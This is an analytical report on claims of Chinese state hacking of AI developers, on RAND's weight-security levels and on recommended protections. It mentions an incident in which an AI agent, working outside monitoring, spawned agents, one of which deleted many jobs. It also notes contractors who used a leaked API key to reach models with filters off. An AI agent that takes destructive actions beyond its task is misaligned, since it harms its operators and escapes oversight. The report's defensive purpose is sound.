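Claims about Chinese hacking tend to become broader as people repeat them. The American agencies' advisory on distillation accused six companies and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of what they were doing. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) kept that distinction, describing "potential government knowledge". The headline of Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, blames China, although the article's summary attributes the distillation to companies based there. Someone who saw only the headline could easily take the distillation for the work of Chinese intelligence.

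A chain of group names can also take an inference further than the evidence. Blaming the Shanghai bureau for Murky Panda's password attacks, for example, requires linking Murky Panda to Silk Typhoon, Silk Typhoon to Hafnium, and Hafnium to the bureau. Even if each link had an 80 percent chance of holding for a particular attack, all three would hold only about half the time.

The MSS is still a reasonable first suspect when a China-linked group steals from a civilian company, because non-military foreign intelligence is part of its job. Later evidence may also confirm the suspicion, as it did with Hafnium. A company trying to keep intruders out may hardly need to know which agency is paying them, but attribution matters a great deal for working out what MSS bureaus want, because each victim wrongly attributed to them makes their interests look broader than they are.

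### CrowdStrike's report on technology companies

On 9 June 2026, CrowdStrike announced a report on threats to technology companies under the heading "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". In its own summary, the company is more cautious, reasoning that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" because China wants technological self-sufficiency. CrowdStrike could infer this from China's goals without anyone having seen a model being stolen.

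None of the summary's three examples of Chinese hacking describes the theft of a model, or of anything else specific to AI. Sunrise Panda targeted technology organisations in East and Southeast Asia, particularly mail systems that might give access to government communications. Murky Panda tried common passwords at many organisations. Warp Panda broke into North American technology companies and kept its access.

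CrowdStrike's list of the full report's key findings includes Chinese targeting of "AI and IP" but no theft of a model. *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, notes that CrowdStrike did not identify the companies targeted. It also mentions the White House's accusation that Chinese entities were distilling American models. Distillation would fit quite well under "AI and IP", but it would not support a claim about hackers because it does not involve breaking into a developer's network.

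Other outlets overstated the main figure in CrowdStrike's report, which attributed more than 58 percent of "state-sponsored targeted intrusions" against technology companies to China-linked groups. Cyber Daily's *Chinese activity on the rise* (2026), for example, reported this as 58 percent of "all intrusions", leaving out the restriction to state-sponsored hackers.

The page for CrowdStrike's podcast *China Targets Technology to Steal AI Capabilities It Can’t Build* applies the 58 percent to state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions, in which a person controls the attack manually. But CrowdStrike's press release attributes 47 percent of those intrusions to a single North Korean group, and the two shares add up to 105 percent.

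CrowdStrike's other figures put a rough upper limit on the Chinese share. Criminals carried out 65 percent of interactive intrusions against technology companies, which leaves at most 35 percent for states. The North Korean group accounted for 47 percent of that remainder, so Chinese groups carried out at most about 19 percent of the total. The 58 percent is compatible with this limit because it measures something else, but the phrase "all intrusions" is misleading.

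Softprom (2026) went further in its account of the report and wrote that state-sponsored hackers were "systematically targeting AI research labs" and companies that build large models. CrowdStrike's summary gives no examples of this. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) was more careful and kept both "likely" and "China-linked".

CrowdStrike said that five named groups targeted technology more than any other industry, not that all Chinese hackers did. On the day of the announcement, according to NTD, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers called logistics "probably the top target" of Chinese hackers. Both statements can be true because there are many other Chinese groups.

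CrowdStrike sells security to the companies it was warning, which is a stronger reason to discount the heading than to distrust the underlying data. The company sees attacks on its customers that outsiders cannot, and customers would have little use for a supplier that invented them. It also had a strong incentive to cite a stolen model to support the heading, so the lack of an example suggests that it did not know of one, or that a customer wanted the theft kept secret.

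Others in this debate have interests too. AI developers can use the threat of Chinese theft to argue for restrictions on Chinese rivals. The Chinese embassy, which dismissed CrowdStrike's report as "vilification and smears", has a reason to deny hacking whether or not it took place.

### The case for precaution

A developer does not need to know that a bureau wants its weights before protecting them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a theft would do $20 billion of harm and has a 5 percent chance of happening in a given year. A measure that halved that chance would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so it would be worth buying at any lower price, even though the theft is unlikely.

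The argument is stronger if current defences are weak. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale of how well a developer can protect its weights, created by RAND, an American research institute. Level 3 should stop criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government.

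Anthropic disputed how the assessments were described and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But in its own August 2026 risk report, Anthropic called state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer was secure enough against them. Such an admission is better evidence than an outside rating, because a company has little reason to understate its own security.

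Weak defences show what might happen if a bureau tried to steal the weights, but they are not evidence that one has tried. Precaution can justify spending money on a threat that nobody has observed, but not telling the public that it has been observed. Precaution also does not settle how to divide the money. If bureaus mostly want a developer's email, a company that spent its whole security budget on its weights would leave the likelier target unprotected.

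### What officials may know

Officials may have evidence of MSS interest in model weights from intercepted messages, human sources or captured servers. The Hafnium case shows that they can withhold such information, since they took four years to publicly name the bureau they accused. The lack of public evidence therefore doesn't rule out much stronger secret evidence.

The secret evidence may not exist, though. Officials can be wrong or careless, as when the Justice Department had to change "victims" to "targets" in its August 2026 announcement. They can also act on less evidence than a court would require, for example when they impose sanctions.

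An official warning deserves more weight the more specific it is. If a named agency stated with high confidence that the MSS had ordered the theft of model weights, that would be significant evidence even if the agency did not release the underlying intelligence. General remarks about Chinese spying on AI are much weaker evidence, because distillation, dishonest employees or attempts to read policy experts' email could all have prompted them.

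### Ten common claims

In the table, a "documented" claim has direct public evidence, even if no court has tested it. A "reasonable inference" goes a step beyond the documented facts. An "unsupported" claim has no direct public evidence, though it may still be true.

| Claim | Grade | Why | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSS bureaus have hacked companies and universities to steal technology | Documented | Detailed indictments name several bureaus | Acquittals, or strong evidence of another culprit, in the main cases |
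| A bureau's hackers broke into a machine learning laboratory | Documented | The Hubei indictment alleges it, without a date or motive | Evidence that prosecutors misidentified the hackers or the victim |
| China-linked hackers have targeted OpenAI's staff | Documented | OpenAI described the emails and malware | Technical evidence that the group was not Chinese |
| An MSS bureau has tried to hack a frontier AI developer | Reasonable inference | Bureaus hack widely, but no public case names a bureau | An indictment or advisory that names both |
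| Bureaus would want a developer's policy emails and research secrets | Reasonable inference | They have stolen similar material elsewhere | An officer's request for them, or a leaked list of priorities that leaves them out |
| State hackers could steal a leading developer's weights today | Reasonable inference | Anthropic says its safeguards do not cover the most capable state attackers | Realistic tests by outsiders with access to internal systems |
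| Chinese AI companies have distilled American models | Documented | Developers reported fraudulent accounts, and three agencies made the same accusation | An independent audit that found another explanation |
| The MSS directs that distillation | Unsupported | The agencies alleged only that the government was likely aware | Orders, payments or shared data connecting the ministry to the companies |
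| Frontier model weights are a collection priority for MSS bureaus | Unsupported | The claim rests on the weights' value and China's general plans | A leaked order, or repeated bureau attacks on systems that hold weights |
| A Chinese state actor has stolen a frontier model's weights | Unsupported | No public case describes such a theft | A developer's disclosure, or a stolen copy found in Chinese hands |

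## What should AI developers change because of this record?

The bureau cases give AI developers good reason to protect their suppliers, research documents and email as carefully as their model weights. Most of these measures would also stop criminals and other countries' spies, so a developer can adopt them without first determining what the MSS wants. How much further it should go depends on how capable it expects attackers to be.

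### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal the weights. They sorted attacks into five categories by the people, time and money behind them, and defined a security level to match each one. A developer at level 3 should therefore withstand attacks in the first three categories.

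| Level | Who might attack | RAND's rough upper limit for one operation | Bureau hackers who might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | None in the main cases |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | A contractor breaking into an inbox |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | A contractor's larger jobs; an employee recruited by a bureau |
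| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | A well-resourced bureau team |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | China's best operators |

The last column is a judgement based on the court cases, since RAND does not grade individual bureaus. It is rough because RAND's categories describe operations rather than organisations, and the same bureau could run a cheap operation one month and an elaborate one the next.

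i-Soon's price of $10,000 or more per inbox suggests that a typical contractor's job belongs at level 2 or the lower end of level 3. But a bureau can give its contractors extra help, such as the malware that an MSS officer supplied in the Guangdong case.

The Hainan bureau had more resources, including a front company, translators and malware from the ministry. No indictment describes close to 100 people working against one target, so a team like Hainan's probably falls between levels 3 and 4. A careful developer would plan for level 4. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, so a developer could face one without being among Beijing's top few targets.

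These placements may be too low. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also measures attackers partly by headcount, and AI agents can now do work that needed several people in 2024.

### Where developers stand

The December 2026 *Financial Times* report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to The Jerusalem Post. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, similarly said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

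Anthropic's own risk report points to a similar rating. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company designed its current protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. RAND expects a level 3 developer to withstand insiders, even a senior researcher, so "just below level 3" seems fair. A bureau could also exploit a gap in protection against insiders, as the Jiangsu bureau allegedly did in Suzhou.

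Anthropic recommends stronger security for the whole industry than it promises for itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, calls for roughly level 4 security at any developer whose models could either automate the work of large research teams or replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. For models that automate research, it plans to fund ambitious security projects and monitor its internal AI development closely.

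The policy used to be stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind less careful competitors.

Other developers have also kept their security commitments flexible. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended level 4 for models able to automate AI research fully, but said that DeepMind's own adoption of the framework might depend on what other companies did. OpenAI's April 2025 framework named no RAND level, but said the company would halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. None of the developers promises in these documents that a state could not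 steal its current models. Even level 4 is meant to protect against a state's standard operations, not its top-priority ones.

### What to protect first

The table lists six priorities that follow from the cases. The last column shows which would be worthwhile even if no bureau were interested in AI.

| Priority | Reason from the cases | Sensible whoever the attacker is? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers and cloud identities | Two bureaus' hackers reached many victims through service providers | Yes |
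| Research secrets as well as weights | Bureau hackers have stolen unpublished research, designs and code | Yes |
| University and small-company partners | Hainan's hackers sent malware from a professor's real account | Yes |
| Policy staff | Hubei's hackers spied on officials and lobbyists during policy disputes | Partly; states want this information most |
| Limits on outbound data | Hackers have copied out hundreds of gigabytes from one victim | Yes |
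| Reporting intrusions to governments | Victims' help has led to warnings and an arrest | Yes, but most useful against states |

#### Suppliers and cloud identities

A developer should give each supplier only the access its job requires and end that access when the job is finished. It should take particular care with cloud identities, the accounts that control its rented computers, because a hacker who takes over a powerful account may be able to copy data without exploiting any software flaw. Anthropic makes staff with such accounts log in again every hour and blocks sensitive commands from unapproved locations.

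An incident in April 2026 shows how a supplier can expose a developer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They could then use Anthropic models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip. Nobody took model weights, and nothing connects the contractors to a bureau.

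#### Research secrets

RAND's 2024 security levels apply to model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted them to research secrets. The paper found these harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. It listed 44 ways to steal such secrets, including questioning a former employee and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts consulted for the paper worried most about people, including staff who accidentally reveal too much at a conference.

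AI developers' main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means letting each person see only the research they need for their work. The same rule has to apply to a company's AI tools, because a coding assistant that can read every project might reveal a secret method to an employee without permission to see it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its research secrets if it thought attackers were more likely to want the weights. The bureau cases are a reason not to assume this, since they include many thefts of research and none of model weights. Level 3 would be a better minimum for research secrets. It requires a company to classify its information formally, watch for insider threats and divide its network, which the researchers think an ordinary company could probably manage.

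#### Partners and policy staff

A developer can control what it sends to a university, even though it cannot run the university's security. Instead of emailing drafts as attachments, it could share them in a workspace that it manages and that partners enter with security keys. Partners would then learn to suspect a file that arrived by email, even from a colleague's real account. Small companies that hold training data may need more direct help, such as free security keys or monitoring that the developer pays for.

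Policy staff need the same account protection as researchers, and it should cover their personal email because SweetSpecter wrote to OpenAI employees at both work and personal addresses. They should also check unexpected invitations by calling the supposed sender at a number they already have, which would have exposed TA419's impersonation of real people. Policy staff rarely need access to research systems, and keeping them off those systems would limit the damage if one of them opened a malicious file.

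#### Limits on outbound data

RAND argues that weights are easier to protect than other secrets because the files are large and few employees need to read them in full. Staff can use a model through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. A cap on outgoing data can stretch a theft over months and give the company time to notice. Anthropic has such caps and requires two people to approve access to weights. It redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls it lists, so outsiders cannot tell how completely those controls work.

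Research documents are small enough to stay under a cap on outbound data, so a developer should also watch where files go. For example, allowing uploads only to approved storage accounts would block the Hainan hackers' use of Dropbox.

Weights may also become a more popular target. Anthropic's risk report, as ai.rud.is summarises it, argues that blocking distillation and checking customers more strictly make theft more attractive by comparison. A developer that takes these steps should therefore improve the security of its weights at the same time.

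#### Reporting intrusions

Companies can help governments catch the people responsible, as GE Aviation did with the Jiangsu officer. When companies report attacks, officials can also warn other likely victims and compare evidence from several companies, which no single victim can do.

A security manager in Suzhou allegedly tipped off the Jiangsu bureau. To guard against a similar leak, a developer should decide in advance which few people will learn of a suspected state intrusion, and at least one of them should work outside the security team.

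California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or injury. An MSS bureau could secretly copy a model without causing either, so the law may not require developers to report it. Developers should agree with the government beforehand to report such thefts anyway.

### What developers have already done

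The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have hired people with intelligence experience. Constantin relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former head of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching for risks among its own staff, and it says it vets them strictly. At Meta, most employees cannot enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

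Locked rooms and vetting protect against recruited insiders, hidden microphones and applicants with false identities, but they do little against a hacker who enters through a supplier or a professor's email account, as bureau hackers did repeatedly. Companies may have stronger network defences they prefer not to describe, so their visible measures are a poor guide to how they divide their security budgets.

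Anthropic (2026) has published some of its plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as public goals rather than binding commitments. By July 2027, it aims to make "a strong majority" of the improvements on a list covering many areas of security. It has also built prototype environments to test how much productivity it would lose under extreme security, and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. In May, it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026).

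Anthropic also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of spying or sabotage. Its current monitoring has gaps. The August risk report describes an employee who, outside the company's automated monitoring, gave an AI agent a task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletions. It believes this was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm it. An insider who copied documents without deleting anything might have gone unnoticed.

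### Costs and objections

#### Slower research

Rosen acknowledges that better security could slow AI development, because it would mean isolating systems, restricting what employees can see and checking suppliers more thoroughly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that security levels 1 and 2 would disrupt research very little, while levels 4 and 5 could change how a company operates. Researchers might have to work in shielded rooms and accept limits on their travel and communications.

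A rough calculation can help a developer decide whether to adopt stricter security. Suppose it would slow research by 5 percent, an invented figure, or about two and a half weeks a year. Suppose also that a theft would give away a six-month lead, and that a week lost either way is equally bad. The stricter security would then be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of such a theft by about ten percentage points. A smaller cut could be enough if a thief might use the model to cause serious harm.

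Anthropic raises a harder version of this objection, that a careful company could fall behind a careless one. This is a good argument for rules that bind every developer, but a weaker one against measures such as controlling suppliers' access, which barely slow a company down and also protect its lead.

#### Money spent against the wrong attacker

A developer that prepares for MSS bureaus could still lose its secrets to criminals, a competitor or another country. But most of the six priorities call for controls that work against all of these attackers. Measures aimed mainly at spies, such as checking invitations to policy staff or warning researchers about paid talks in China, require few resources.

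The objection is much stronger against the most expensive measures. Few criminals would try to read a computer's faint electromagnetic signals, so shielding a building against this makes sense only if a capable state might attack. The bureau cases do not show hackers doing anything like it. A developer that pays for level 5 should do so because its models could be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands, not because of what bureaus have done. But suitable buildings and verified supply chains take years to prepare, so a company that might need level 5 later has reason to plan now.

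#### Suspicion of staff of Chinese origin

Worry about MSS recruitment can easily turn into suspicion of anyone with a Chinese name. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, shows the danger. Its prosecutors meant to fight economic espionage, and their cases included that of the Jiangsu officer convicted in 2021. But they also charged many academics, without accusing them of spying, for failing to disclose links to China, often on grant forms.

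In 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the China Initiative. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted. Many of the others were abroad or awaiting trial, so the conviction rate doesn't measure how many were innocent. But some prominent cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT. The official who ended the initiative said he had found no evidence that prejudice drove its decisions, but he also said it had helped create a harmful perception of bias.

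The damage went beyond the people charged. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and that many had considered leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, but even a much lower figure would be a problem for AI developers. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, people with undergraduate degrees from China made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions. If suspicion drove some of them to Chinese companies, they would legally take their knowledge with them.

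A bureau can put pressure on an employee whose parents live in China, so developers have reason to offer such employees confidential help if someone approaches them, and to make sure that asking for it does not harm their careers. Developers should not treat these employees as suspects, since nearly all of them will never work for a bureau. A company that watched only its Chinese staff would have missed the Saudi engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI. Rules about who can open which files, and alerts when anyone copies an unusual number of them, should apply to everyone.

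### What only governments can supply

Developers cannot reach the highest levels alone. Rosen says they would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's specialist knowledge. An intelligence agency might learn from an intercepted message that a bureau had chosen a particular company or supplier as a target, which the company could otherwise discover only by being attacked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some measures at levels 4 and 5, including vetting staff to government standards, might be impossible without government help.

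Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the top security level, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to specify what an AI data centre would need to get there. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, went further, telling the *Financial Times* that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A requirement would also address Anthropic's worry about careless competitors, at least among American companies.

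Government help has its own drawbacks. American security clearances are normally open only to citizens, so a developer that required them for its most sensitive work would exclude many of its best researchers, including many from China. The developer could avoid most of this by using lighter vetting for people who handle model weights and requiring clearances only for the few who receive classified warnings.

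Governments can also arrest hackers who travel, impose sanctions on the contractors who employ them, and press Beijing directly, which are powers no company can or should have. None of this has stopped the bureaus so far. The Hubei group allegedly kept hacking until November 2023, years after the first bureau indictments, so developers should not count on deterrence to protect them.
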